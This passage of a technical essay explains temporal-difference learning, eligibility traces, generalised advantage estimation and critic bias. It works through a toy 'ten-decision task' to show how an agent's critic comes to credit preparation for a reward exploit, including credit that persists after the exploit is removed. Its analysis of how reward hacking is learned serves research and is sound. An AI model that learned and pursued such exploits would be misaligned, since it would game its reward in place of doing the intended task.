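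Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified lock and 1 million training steps. On clean data, the error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold as the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. This growth did not occur with a 64-step target or with their own method, which lengthens a target only through actions to which the critic assigns high values.

That increase is far larger than their analysis predicts. With eight times as many steps, random errors of a fixed size would make the total about 2.8 times larger, and errors of the same sign would make it eight times larger, so the individual TD errors must have grown too. One possible reason is that the reward hadn't finished propagating. Their default target network also moves by 0.005 per step, so crossing 4,096 states would take about four fifths of the training run even if the critic fitted perfectly. The lock also amplifies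 mistakes at the start, since the value of every wrong action depends on the value of the first state. The experiment shows convincingly that one-step TD can fail on long chains, but it doesn't separate the effects of accumulated error and unfinished propagation.

### More data doesn't solve it

Park and colleagues also tested whether large amounts of data would overcome the problem in four simulated robot tasks, which included steering a humanoid through a giant maze and rearranging eight cubes. They trained on fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and several stopped improving well below full success. They made one method's network up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, but it still didn't master the tasks.

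The most direct comparison is between an actor-critic method with one-step targets and a version that differed only in adding up 25 or 50 rewards before using a value estimate. After a million training steps on the largest dataset, the success rate in the maze was 5% with one-step targets and 82% with the longer ones. By then, the longer targets had made little difference in two button puzzles, and both versions still failed completely on the task with eight cubes. The methods that made progress on that task split the policy into two levels, one to choose subgoals and one to reach them, so an agent can fail at a long task because of its policy as well as its critic.

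All these tasks reward behaviour the designers wanted. One-step TD learning struggles with a long chain whether it ends in an exploit or in legitimate success. An agent that fails to learn a distant exploit for this reason would probably also fail to learn legitimate plans of the same length.

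## What do eligibility traces change?

Eligibility traces combine the gradual credit of one-step TD learning with the immediate but noisier credit of full returns, and λ sets the proportions.

### From n-step returns to the λ-return

An n-step return adds up n rewards and then uses the critic's estimate for the state the agent has reached:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step return is the TD target, and if the episode ends within n steps, it is the full return. The 64-step targets that helped Park and colleagues on the combination lock were n-step returns. In the ten-decision task, 5-step returns would carry the exploit's reward back to decision 6 in the first pass and to decision 1 in the second.

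The λ-return averages the n-step returns of every length, and each extra step multiplies the weight by λ:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ) [Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …]

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights sum to one. The n-step returns that reach the end of the episode all equal the full return, so the full return's weight is their combined weight, which is λ⁹ for decision 1.

### Why a trace gives the same updates

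An algorithm can compute a λ-return only after it has seen the later rewards. TD(λ), which Richard Sutton published in 1988, gets the same result by looking backwards. It keeps a number e(s) for each state, the eligibility trace, which starts every episode at zero. At each step the algorithm multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and uses the current TD error δₜ to update every state in proportion to its trace:

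V(s) ← V(s) + α δₜ eₜ(s)

To see why the two views agree, write the λ-return in terms of the next one:

Gₜ^λ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁^λ]

Subtracting V(sₜ) from both sides and collecting the TD error gives

Gₜ^λ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλ [Gₜ₊₁^λ − V(sₜ₊₁)]

The bracket on the right has the same form as the left side, one step later. Expanding it again and again leaves

Gₜ^λ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

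A TD error updates the value of a state visited k steps earlier, or of an action taken k steps earlier if the critic estimates action values, with weight (γλ)ᵏ. This is the factor by which the trace has decayed after k steps. The forward view sums the TD errors for one state at a time, while the backward view applies each TD error to all the states.

*On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) explains that the totals match exactly if the critic doesn't change during the episode. In the ten-decision task, they match even if the algorithm updates after every decision, because no state occurs twice and no update changes a state's value before the agent reaches it. On off-policy data, algorithms often have to cut the trace short.

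### Small weights delay the credit

If the exploit comes nine steps after the preparation and there is no discount, its TD error reaches the preparation with weight λ⁹. The table also shows how many passes it takes for half the exploit's reward to reach decision 1, assuming a step size of 0.1 and an agent that prepares and exploits in every episode.

| λ | Weight at decision 1 (λ⁹) | Passes until half the reward arrives |
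|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 0.5 | about 0.002 | 51 |
| 0.9 | about 0.39 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |

At λ = 0.5 the direct credit across all nine steps is negligible, yet the reward arrives in about half the time that one-step learning needs. The trace can carry part of the reward back two or three decisions in one pass. This raises the estimates for those decisions, and the next pass can carry the reward back further from there.

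The coin argument from one-step learning extends to this case. Without a trace, the reward needed ten heads to reach decision 1. With one, it needs a single head plus another for each of the nine steps that the trace fails to bridge, and each step fails independently with probability 1 − λ. The share of the reward that has arrived after m passes is

P(Binomial(m, α) ≥ 1 + Binomial(9, 1 − λ))

On average this takes 1 + 9(1 − λ) heads, which is 5.5 at λ = 0.5 and 1.9 at λ = 0.9.

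At λ = 0.5, about 99.8% of the credit can reach the preparation only through later episodes that include it, so that credit never arrives if the agent stops preparing. The agent is less likely to stop at λ = 0.9. If all estimates start at zero, the first exploiting episode raises the estimate for preparing to about 0.06, whereas with one-step updates it stayed below zero for 63 passes.

### Generalised advantage estimation

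The same weights work in a policy gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, replace the term Gₜ − V(sₜ) in the update with

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1 this is the full return minus the baseline. With λ = 0 it is a single TD error.

Suppose the critic in the ten-decision task gives exact values for the starting policy. Preparing then produces a TD error of −0.2 + 1.1 − 0.995 = −0.095. The routine decisions produce TD errors of zero, and decision 10 produces +0.9 for an exploit or −0.1 for an honest finish. In an episode with an exploit, the preparation receives a credit of −0.095 + 0.9λ⁹. This is +0.805 at λ = 1, as in REINFORCE with the same baseline, but +0.25 at λ = 0.9 and −0.09 at λ = 0.5.

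With an exact critic, the TD errors at decision 10 average to zero, so the average credit over all prepared episodes is −0.095 whatever the value of λ, and λ affects only the noise. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 cuts the variance that decision 10 adds to the preparation's credit from 0.09 to about 0.014. If each routine decision also brings +1 or −1 at random, the variance that these decisions add falls from 8 to about 3.5.

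Schulman and colleagues interpret the formula as reward shaping, which changes the rewards but leaves the advantages unchanged. Each TD error is a reshaped reward that includes the change in estimated value. With an exact critic, an action's expected effect appears entirely in its own reshaped reward, so later reshaped rewards add only noise, which a steeper discount γλ can remove. For an agent that always exploits, an exact critic would value the first prepared state at 2, and the preparation would get full credit at decision 1 without an eligibility trace.

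They also point out that a discount below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong. In their experiments, λ worked best at 0.92 to 0.98 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated biped learning to walk. One-step estimates (λ = 0) had too much bias and performed poorly. The walking tasks gave reward at every step, so the experiments are weak evidence about the best setting for a single late reward. At λ = 0.99, the weight falls to 0.91 after nine steps and 0.37 after a hundred, and it almost vanishes over the thousands of tokens in a language model's response.

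### Why the best λ changes during training

Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned the trade-off between bias and variance into a formula. They analyse a simplified algorithm that evaluates a fixed policy in phases. In each phase it collects M new episodes from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of their n-step returns. Let Δⱼ be the largest error in any state after phase j. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − ε

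Δⱼ ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] √(3 log(n/ε)/M) + γⁿΔⱼ₋₁

The first term is the variance from n random rewards, which grows with n. The second is the bias from the old estimates, which shrinks with n because a longer return depends less on them.

Applying the bound over successive phases shows how n affects both how fast the bound falls and where it settles. With γ = 0.9, M = 3,000, ε = 0.1 and an initial error of 1, 25-step returns lower the bound to 0.76 in one phase, while one-step returns need six. But the bound for 25-step returns settles at about 0.74, while the bound for one-step returns continues down to 0.48. Long returns are better while the critic is poor, since its estimates add little, and short ones are better once it is good. The best plan is therefore to start with a large n and reduce it. Kearns and Singh derive a similar bound and a similar decreasing schedule for λ. They tested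 the predictions for n on a ring of five states, where larger n again gave faster learning and a higher final error, and a decreasing schedule beat every fixed value they tried.

The bound is a worst case, and Pan and Schölkopf (2026) note in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* that it omits two sources of variance: which state the agent is in after n steps, and the noise already in the old estimates. They include both and prove that, after many phases, n-step TD has no more variance than Monte Carlo estimation for any n. The bound also doesn't guarantee improvement on an undiscounted task like the ten-decision one, because at γ = 1 the old error never shrinks.

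Decreasing λ over training makes sense only if the critic keeps improving. *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) describes an earlier analysis, according to which λ should stay large if even the best available linear critic is inaccurate. A critic can also become less accurate when the policy changes, as it does while the agent is still learning a hack.

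Suppose the agent now exploits in half of all prepared episodes, but the critic still values the prepared states at 1.1, which was correct when the agent exploited in a tenth of them. Preparing is now worth 1.3, against 1.0 for not preparing. With generalised advantage estimation, the average credit for preparing exceeds that for not preparing by

0.4λ⁹ − 0.1

This is +0.3 at λ = 1, the correct difference, and about +0.05 at λ = 0.9. Below λ = 0.86 it is negative, so the update makes preparation rarer even though it has become worthwhile. A low λ can therefore delay the hack until the critic catches up. The critic normally lags somewhat in this kind of training. Schulman and colleagues deliberately update the policy before they refit the critic, because a critic that fitted the new batch perfectly would reduce every TD error to zero and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

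### Crediting steps the agent did not take

An ordinary trace records only what happened in the current episode. Van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, replace it with the average trace over all the ways the agent has reached its current state s:

z(s) = E[eₜ | sₜ = s]

With an expected trace, a TD error in state s also updates states and actions that could have led to s but didn't this time. For example, when a key opens a door to an unexpected reward, an ordinary trace credits picking up that key, while an expected trace can also credit picking up a spare one.

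In a small grid world where the first reward came in the seventh episode, one-step TD updated one state and TD(λ) updated the states along that episode's path. Expected traces also updated states along paths from the six earlier episodes, which had ended without reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, if the state contains everything relevant to the future, expected traces leave the average update unchanged and never increase the variance of the updates. In a task with up to 128 parallel routes to the same final state, error grew quickly with the number of routes under TD(λ) and more slowly under expected traces. Expected traces also sped up learning in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, the two Atari games tested.

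An expected trace can credit a skipped preparation only if another route leads to the same state. In the ten-decision task, an episode without preparation never reaches a state that preparation could have led to, so the skipped step gets no credit. If there were two equally common ways to prepare, and both led to the same prepared states, an exploit after the first would credit each with half of λ⁹. The agent could then learn the second way before any episode had combined it with the exploit.

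If the agent couldn't tell from the state at decision 10 whether it had prepared, the average trace there would mix prepared and unprepared episodes in their usual proportions. A successful exploit would then give 95% of the early credit to not preparing. An ordinary trace would still give all of that credit to preparing, because it records what the agent did in that episode. Van Hasselt and colleagues provide a second setting, η, that blends the two kinds of trace.

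### Traces in deep networks

A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so the trace becomes a decaying sum of past gradients, with one number for each weight. One TD error then changes the estimates for many past states, and for other states that share the same weights. Elelimy and White write that, until recently, most researchers believed traces didn't work with neural networks. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, avoids traces by collecting a batch of experience and then computing the forward view.

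Part of the difficulty is that the updates vary a lot in size. An agent that learns from each step as it comes, without stored data, can't average out the noise. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) adds that the high correlation between successive gradients causes this variation. It describes an agent that limits its step size according to the size of the trace.

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the step size by its effect. Their algorithm sets how much the recent predictions should change, as a fraction of the TD error, then solves for a step size that roughly achieves this. The simpler method of dividing by the squared size of the trace shrinks the update by a factor of 1 − λ when past gradients point the same way, so the longest and most consistent traces pass back the least credit. On simulated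 robots, their agent was more stable than an earlier streaming agent. When they removed reward scaling, a common stabiliser, the earlier agent's score on a four-legged robot fell from about 4,900 to 560, while their agent's score fell only from about 5,500 to 5,400.

Elelimy and White identify a separate problem with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which change the step size for each weight during training. Most implementations multiply the finished trace by the current step size, so the update for an early action uses a step size computed for a later moment, and the forward and backward views no longer agree. The step size has to enter the trace when the action is taken, but Adam can't compute it then because, in the forward view, its step sizes depend on later TD errors. Elelimy and White's optimiser computes step sizes from the gradients of the predictions alone, which are already available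 when the action is taken. With this optimiser, an actor-critic agent learned to control a simulated humanoid, while the same agent with Adam or plain gradient descent did not.

The mismatch may not always matter much in practice. In Sharifnassab and colleagues' method, the step size also multiplies the finished trace, and their agent learns well. Elelimy and White used λ = 0.8 throughout, so the weight drops below 1% after 21 steps. Their results therefore show that traces can train deep networks, but not that traces can carry credit directly across long gaps.

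## When are bootstrapped values more accurate than full returns?

One-step TD learning needs many passes to carry a reward back, but an algorithm that stores its data can repeat the passes until the estimates stop changing. The delay then only adds computation, so the methods can be judged by how close their final estimates are to the true values. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) compares TD with Monte Carlo estimation in this way. Both methods receive the same batch of complete episodes, played under one fixed policy, and keep a table with one estimate per state. Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns as before. TD finds a set of estimates in which each state's estimate equals the average, over all recorded visits to that state, of the reward plus the estimate for the next state.

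### Pooling data from different routes

Cheikhi and Russo's opening example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click on any version arrive at the same checkout page. Suppose the shop shows each version to 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 5% of those who click buy. The Monte Carlo estimate for one version uses only that version's sales, about five, so its typical error is 45% of the true value. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the checkout page's sale rate, which it estimates from all 10,000 visitors who clicked, so its typical error is about 10%.

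A formula gives the size of this gain for any state s. Let P(s) be the chance that an episode visits s, N(x) the average number of visits to state x per episode, and m(x) the average number of visits to x when starting from s. Let σ²(x) be the variance of the reward plus the true value of the next state, starting from x. A return differs from the true value of s by the sum of the TD errors along the way, computed with true values. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. For a large number n of episodes, the mean squared errors are approximately

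Monte Carlo: Σₓ m(x) σ²(x) / (n P(s))

TD: Σₓ m(x)² σ²(x) / (n N(x))

Monte Carlo estimation averages only over the nP(s) episodes that visited s. TD averages what happens at x over all nN(x) visits to x, wherever they came from. Dividing each TD term by its Monte Carlo counterpart gives

c(s, x) = P(s) m(x) / N(x)

which is the share of all visits to x that came by way of s. The ratio of the two mean squared errors is the average of c(s, x) over all states x, weighted by m(x)σ²(x), the variance that each state contributes. Cheikhi and Russo call this average the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. It is small when most of the variance arises in states that other routes also reach. In the shop, 95% of the variance arises at the checkout, where c is 1/100, and the rest arises at the page itself, where c is 1. The coefficient is 0.055, so TD's mean squared error is about 18 times smaller.

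The coefficient can't exceed 1, so with enough data TD is never less accurate than Monte Carlo estimation in this setting. For preparation in the ten-decision task, the coefficient equals 1, because every episode that reaches a prepared state has come through the preparation. TD has no other routes to learn from, so the two methods give the same estimate.

Now suppose there were ten ways to prepare, each used in 0.5% of episodes, and all of them led to the same prepared states. After 2,000 episodes, the agent would have tried each way about ten times. With full returns, the estimated value of each way would have a typical error of 0.095, and about a third of the ways would not yet have led to an exploit. TD would estimate the value of each way using all 100 episodes in which the agent prepared, which would cut the typical error to 0.03. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation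 with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which k actions lead to one later state, and TD reduces the variance by a factor of k.

Pan and Schölkopf found a related effect when TD keeps updating on new data. In their test, an agent moved around a ring of eight states, and each state received the same number of new samples in every phase. When moves were deterministic, TD had the same error as Monte Carlo estimation. When the agent had a 25% chance of staying where it was, TD's error fell. Samples from one state now led to several next states, whose estimates had partly independent errors, and averaging cancelled some of those errors. In the ten-decision task, the path from preparation to exploit has no randomness before decision 10, so this averaging offers no gain there either.

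### Comparing two actions

To choose between actions, an agent needs the difference between their values more than the values themselves. TD has a further advantage when two actions lead to a common state, because it uses the same estimate of that state for both, and any error in that estimate cancels in the comparison. Monte Carlo estimates the two values from separate episodes, so their errors don't cancel.

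Cheikhi and Russo measure how soon this happens with the trajectory crossing time, H. They pair episodes that start from one action with episodes that start from the other, choosing the pairing that makes them meet as early as possible. H is the average time until one episode reaches a state that the other has already visited or is visiting. For two starting points s and s′ that never occur in the same episode, they prove that, with many episodes,

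n × (Monte Carlo squared error) ≥ σ²ₘᵢₙ [T(s)/P(s) + T(s′)/P(s′)]

n × (TD squared error) ≤ 2σ²ₘₐₓ H / min(P(s), P(s′))

where T is the average remaining length of the episode, and σ²ₘᵢₙ and σ²ₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest one-step variances. The Monte Carlo error grows with the length of the episode, while the bound on the TD error depends only on the part before the paths cross.

One simulation used a process with five states in each layer, where every step leads to a random state in the next layer. With 2,000 episodes of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a state and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two states. Monte Carlo's error for the difference grew in proportion to episode length, while TD's stayed the same. In another process, each starting state had its own path for a set number of steps before the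 paths joined. TD's advantage was smaller when the paths joined later, and there was none when they joined only at the end of the episode.

Suppose each routine decision in the ten-decision task offers two actions that lead to the same next state. TD gives both actions the same value, which is correct because the choice doesn't matter. Full returns give them different averages, depending on which action happened to occur in the few episodes that ended in an exploit.

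TD's advantage is limited when it estimates the value of preparation, because an exploit that needs preparation is possible only in states that differ from the unprepared ones. If the agent can't make up for a missed preparation later, the prepared and unprepared paths can't reach the same state until the agent has used the exploit or lost the chance to. TD can therefore remove noise that arises after that point, but not noise that arises between the preparation and the exploit.

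The noise after the exploit can still be large. Suppose the task continued for 90 steps after decision 10, with a random reward of +1 or −1 at each step, in states that no longer depended on the preparation. After 200 episodes, ten of them with preparation, the estimated difference between preparing and not preparing would have a typical error of 3.1 with full returns and 0.095 with TD. The true difference under the starting policy is −0.1, so neither estimate would reliably show its sign after this batch, but TD would need about a thousandth as many episodes as full returns to determine it.

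### Exploits that are rarely reached

If an exploit requires a long run of particular steps, few episodes may contain it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies how much data it takes to estimate such rare events accurately. It measures error relative to the true value, because an error of 0.001 matters little when the true probability is one half but is as large as the true value when that probability is 0.001.

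In one of Cheng and Weare's tests, a process moves randomly along a row of states and tends to linger at either end or in the middle. The task is to estimate the chance that it reaches the far end before the near end. From a state next to the near end, this chance shrinks exponentially as the row gets longer, so the error of full returns grows exponentially. The error of batch TD grew more slowly than the cube of the number of states. Cheng and Weare also prove a cubic bound on batch TD's error for a wider class of processes in which likely short moves connect all the states.

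The result depends on how the starting states are chosen. Cheng and Weare got this result by drawing them evenly from the whole row. When they instead drew states in proportion to how often the process naturally visits them, TD's relative error also grew exponentially, and with 80 states TD usually failed to produce an estimate.

A simpler hack shows why. Suppose it takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right half the time, and any mistake ends the episode. The chance of completing it is 1 in 1,024. If every episode begins at the first step, TD's estimate is the product of the observed success rates at the ten steps. Each step's successes are the next step's attempts, so the intermediate counts cancel, leaving completed hacks divided by episodes, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. But if the data instead contain 100 attempts at each step, TD reaches a relative error of about 32% from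 1,000 attempts in total. Full returns from the first step would need about 10,000 episodes to match that.

TD therefore gets little help with this kind of hack when training always restarts the task from the beginning, but starting some episodes halfway through could help a lot. Cheng and Weare also note that TD methods that update step by step, without solving for the whole batch, converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

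### When the critic cannot detect the preparation

Pooling is valid only if the pooled episodes have the same expected return from that point on. In the shop example, suppose one version of the page promises a discount that doesn't exist. It gets twice as many clicks as an ordinary version, but only 1% of those visitors buy, so it is worth less than half as much. TD would still score it about twice as high, because TD credits each click with the average sale rate at the checkout. Showing the pages to more visitors wouldn't correct this.

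The same problem can hide the value of preparation. Suppose that in the ten-decision task the exploit always follows once the agent has prepared, but the critic's input contains only the number of the current decision. This could happen if the policy has more information than the critic, or if the environment gives the reward automatically. At decisions 2 to 10, the critic then gives prepared and unprepared episodes the same estimate. If the agent prepares in 5% of episodes, that estimate settles at 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05. The table shows the resulting scores at decision 1.

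| Method | Preparing | Not preparing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns | 1.80 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| λ = 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.03 | +0.19 |
| One-step TD | 0.85 | 1.05 | −0.20 |

One-step TD adds the same 1.05 to both actions, so their estimates differ only by the immediate loss of 0.2 from preparing. This is true however often the agent prepares. An agent that followed these estimates would stop preparing, although preparing earns 0.8 more.

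With an eligibility trace, the difference is λ⁹ − 0.2, which is positive when λ exceeds 0.84. If the exploit came a hundred steps after the preparation, λ would have to exceed 0.984. The previous section described a similar error that disappears once a lagging critic catches up with the policy. The error here remains however long training lasts, because the critic lacks the information to correct it.

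Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, use such disagreements to detect missing information. In their introductory example, a T-shaped maze, the colour of the first square indicates which way to turn at the far end. The corridor squares all look alike, so an agent without memory has lost this information by the time it must turn. They prove that if the agent's observations contain everything relevant to the future, one-step TD and full returns converge to the same action values. If relevant information is missing, the two usually differ, and if any policy reveals a difference, almost every policy does. Sometimes the effects of the hidden information cancel exactly and no difference appears, but adding a small random memory usually reveals one.

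Allen and colleagues then trained agents with a memory and two critics, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, and penalised the difference between the critics. The penalty encourages the memory to keep information that the low-λ critic lacks. In four difficult tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, these agents learned faster and reached higher final scores than agents with an ordinary memory. In one task, where a rover has to find valuable rocks, the agents trained with the penalty learned to look for rocks, while the ordinary agents quickly learned to leave at once for a small certain reward and never improved on that. A memory trained this way would presumably also help an agent learn an exploit that depends on a preparation it can no longer observe.

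### A critic that remembers everything

Giving the critic the whole history of the episode would show whether the agent had prepared, but it would also remove most of the pooling. Cheikhi and Russo point out that if the shop's records distinguish visitors at the checkout by the page they came from, TD becomes no better than Monte Carlo estimation. In the ten-decision task, two equivalent actions at each routine decision would give 256 different histories between preparation and decision 10. If a table had a separate entry for each history, data from one would do almost nothing to improve the estimates for the others. Ideally, the critic's input would include whether the agent prepared and leave out the routine choices, but the algorithm has no advance information about which of the two matters.

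A neural network doesn't keep a separate entry for each history, so it may pool data from histories that are only similar. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, provide some evidence that it does. They trained language models to predict the label of a text, such as whether a film review is positive, after each token. The usual method trains every prediction towards the final label, like a full return, whereas theirs trains it largely towards the model's own later predictions, like TD. For a table of states in layers of width W, they show that pure one-step targets reduce the squared error at the start by a factor of W.

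The TD-like method was more accurate than full returns on all four text benchmarks, although the result for tables predicts no gain there. A language model's input is the whole text so far, so two texts that have diverged never share a state again. For one family of models, the improvement was about as large as from using a base model ten times the size. Apparently, data from one history improves the estimates for similar histories. It is less certain that this helps credit preparatory actions, since a network that treats similar histories alike might overlook the one early action that distinguishes them.

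### Experiments with delayed, sparse and noisy rewards

*TD OR NOT TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared the methods in experiments with neural networks before most of this theory existed. The agents moved through a maze in a three-dimensional video game and collected health kits, each worth a reward of 1. The Monte Carlo agent learned from the sum of the rewards over the next 32 steps, which covers fewer steps than a full return and so is less noisy. The other agents used either a form of Q-learning or an actor-critic method, and added up 5 or 20 rewards before bootstrapping.

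- **Delayed rewards.** When the reward arrived 2 steps after the agent collected a kit, scores fell by 8–12% for the Monte Carlo agent and the 20-step agents, and by 30–40% for the 5-step agents. With a delay of 8 steps, the 5-step agents could hardly survive an episode and the others lost 30–70%. The Monte Carlo agent was best throughout, but with a delay of 32 steps every method failed.
- **Sparse rewards.** With only two kits in the maze, the Monte Carlo agent did as well as 20-step Q-learning and better than the rest. A human player took 44 steps on average to get from one kit to the next, which is longer than the agent's 32-step horizon.
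- **Noisy rewards.** When the reward was the change in the agent's health, the Monte Carlo agent's score changed by less than 1%, while the bootstrapping agents did clearly worse.
- **Rewards at the end.** When an episode ended with the first kit, the Monte Carlo agent scored 43 and 20-step Q-learning scored 76.

The 5-step agents probably failed for the same reason as in the hidden-preparation case. Their input was the current image and a few measurements such as health, and neither showed that a delayed reward was coming. Because the reward was delayed by 8 steps, the 5-step target for collecting a kit included neither the reward nor a state from which the critic could have predicted it.

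The result for noise is harder to apply to the theory. Health fell on a fixed schedule and could not exceed 100, which made much of the variation deterministic. The 32-step limit also kept noise from accumulating. When Amiranashvili and colleagues lengthened the bootstrapping agents' targets towards true full returns, performance fell, and targets of about 20 steps worked best.

They attribute the Monte Carlo agent's success to targets made of real rewards being more reliable for learning to interpret images. To test this, they trained the image-processing layers with one method, froze them, and retrained the remaining layers. When the remaining layers were retrained with 20-step Q-learning, agents scored 32 on a combat task if their image layers had been trained with Monte Carlo targets, and 18 if they had been trained with 20-step Q-learning.

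Later tests by Penedones and colleagues complicate this explanation, because they show that complex images don't always favour full returns. The tests measured how accurately networks learned the value of a fixed policy. In four Atari games, with a stack of images as input, TD did well with every amount of data, while a single network trained on full returns did poorly. In most of the two-dimensional mazes, with a pair of coordinates as input, full returns were more accurate than TD when there were many episodes and less accurate when there were few. TD did worst near the maze walls, where the networks smoothed out a sharp change in value and bootstrapping spread the error further.

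Their own method uses TD by default but checks each target against a range predicted by three networks trained on full returns. If the target falls outside the range, the method uses the middle of the range. Across ten test environments, it usually came close to the better of TD and full returns. But it would miss the hidden preparation, because it compares the values of states. In that example, TD and full returns produce the same state values, 1.04 before decision 1 and 1.05 afterwards, and differ only in the values they give to actions.

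## How can a critic value a state from which an exploit is merely available?

If the agent usually exploits after preparing, the prepared states have a high value. A bootstrapping algorithm then reinforces the actions that lead to those states, even in an episode where the agent never uses the exploit.

### Credit without a completed exploit

Suppose the agent in the ten-decision task still prepares in only 5% of episodes but now exploits in 90% of those, so q = 0.9. An accurate critic gives every prepared state a value of 1.9, since the agent will get 1 and has a 90% chance of getting 1 more. The starting state is worth 0.05 × 1.7 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.035. Preparing therefore produces a TD error of

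−0.2 + 1.9 − 1.035 = +0.665

The algorithm can compute this as soon as the agent reaches decision 2, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes it.

| Credit for preparing | Episode ends in the exploit | Episode ends honestly | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | +0.665 | +0.665 | +0.665 | 0 |
| λ = 0.9 | +0.70 | +0.32 | +0.665 | 0.12 |
| Full return | +0.765 | −0.235 | +0.665 | 0.30 |

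As under the starting policy, the average is the same for every λ, but the methods differ in the one in ten prepared episodes that end honestly. In those episodes, full returns make preparing less likely, while one-step TD reinforces it as strongly as if the exploit had happened. With one-step TD, the negative error of 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 comes at decision 10 and makes the honest finish less likely. Such an episode reinforces preparing for any λ below about 0.967.

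Removing every exploiting episode from the policy's training data might therefore not stop the agent from learning to prepare for the exploit. If the critic had already learned its values from unfiltered data, the remaining honest episodes would each give preparing a credit of +0.665. With a tabular critic, though, the value of 1.9 can only come from earlier episodes that ended in the exploit.

Under the starting policy, the one-step credit for preparing was −0.095. It is now positive because the critic's target changes with the policy. *TPPO* (2026) describes the same shift in critics for language models.

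A lagging critic can also keep rewarding preparation after the exploit is gone. Suppose the designers remove the exploit once the critic has learned the value of 1.9. With full returns, preparing gets negative credit in the next prepared episode. With one-step TD, a table and a step size of 0.1, the drop in value has to move back from decision 10 just as the reward did, so the estimates favour preparing for about 110 more prepared episodes. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) suggests lagging values as one possible reason why PPO did worse than the paper's own method on language models, although it is concerned with noise in the advantages, not credit with the wrong sign.

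### Carrying value into a task where the exploit never occurred

A neural network can give a high value to a state it was never trained on. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that value can spread between separate episodes only if the critic gives similar states similar values. Critics for language models depend almost entirely on this generalization, because the same state seldom occurs twice.

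Take two versions of the ten-decision task, A and B. In A the agent has learned to exploit, while in B it never has. Let κ be the fraction of an update to a prepared state in A that also appears in the matching state in B. If both estimates start at 1 and the critic then learns the value of 1.9 in A, its estimate in B becomes 1 + 0.9κ. With κ = 0.8 this is 1.72. If the critic values B's starting state at 1, preparing in B gets a one-step credit of

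−0.2 + 1.72 − 1 = +0.52

The credit is positive whenever κ exceeds 0.22.

Whether this credit is correct depends on what would happen at decision 10 in B. The policy is usually a neural network too, and it may generalize exploiting from A to B. If the exploit works in B and the policy would use it more than 20% of the time, the sign of the credit is correct, and the agent avoids a long search. If the exploit works but the policy wouldn't use it, the credit is false for the current policy. The credit still leads the agent more often to the only state where it could discover the exploit, so it may later become correct. If B has no exploit, preparing just loses 0.2.

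In that last case, each prepared episode in B ends with an honest reward of 1 and lowers the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic learns from full returns with a step size of 0.1. If it trained only on B, 13 prepared episodes would bring the estimate below 1.2, the point at which preparing no longer appears worthwhile. If it also keeps training on A, it needs about 35, because each correction in B also lowers the estimate in A, and further training on A then raises both estimates again. This multiplies the rate of correction by 1 − κ², so a critic that represents the two tasks almost identically takes very long to learn separate values for them. Learning from one-step targets would be slower still.

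At a preparation rate of 5%, the agent needs 700 episodes of B to collect 35 prepared ones. The false credit shortens the wait, since it makes the agent prepare more often and so collect the evidence against it faster. But if B comes up rarely in training, the estimate may stay wrong for the whole run. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its estimates at all. One example of reward hacking in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an agent of this kind that chooses actions missing from the data only because the critic extrapolates badly to them.

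Policy gradients on full returns don't use the values of later states, so this kind of false credit can't arise. The agent might still prepare in B because its policy generalises from A. So if an agent prepares in a new task, that doesn't show that the critic was responsible.

### How far do trained critics generalise?

The calculation above assumed a large κ, but experiments suggest that bootstrapping makes κ small. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measures interference, the inner product of the gradients at two states. When this product is positive, an update that improves the prediction at one state tends to improve the prediction at the other.

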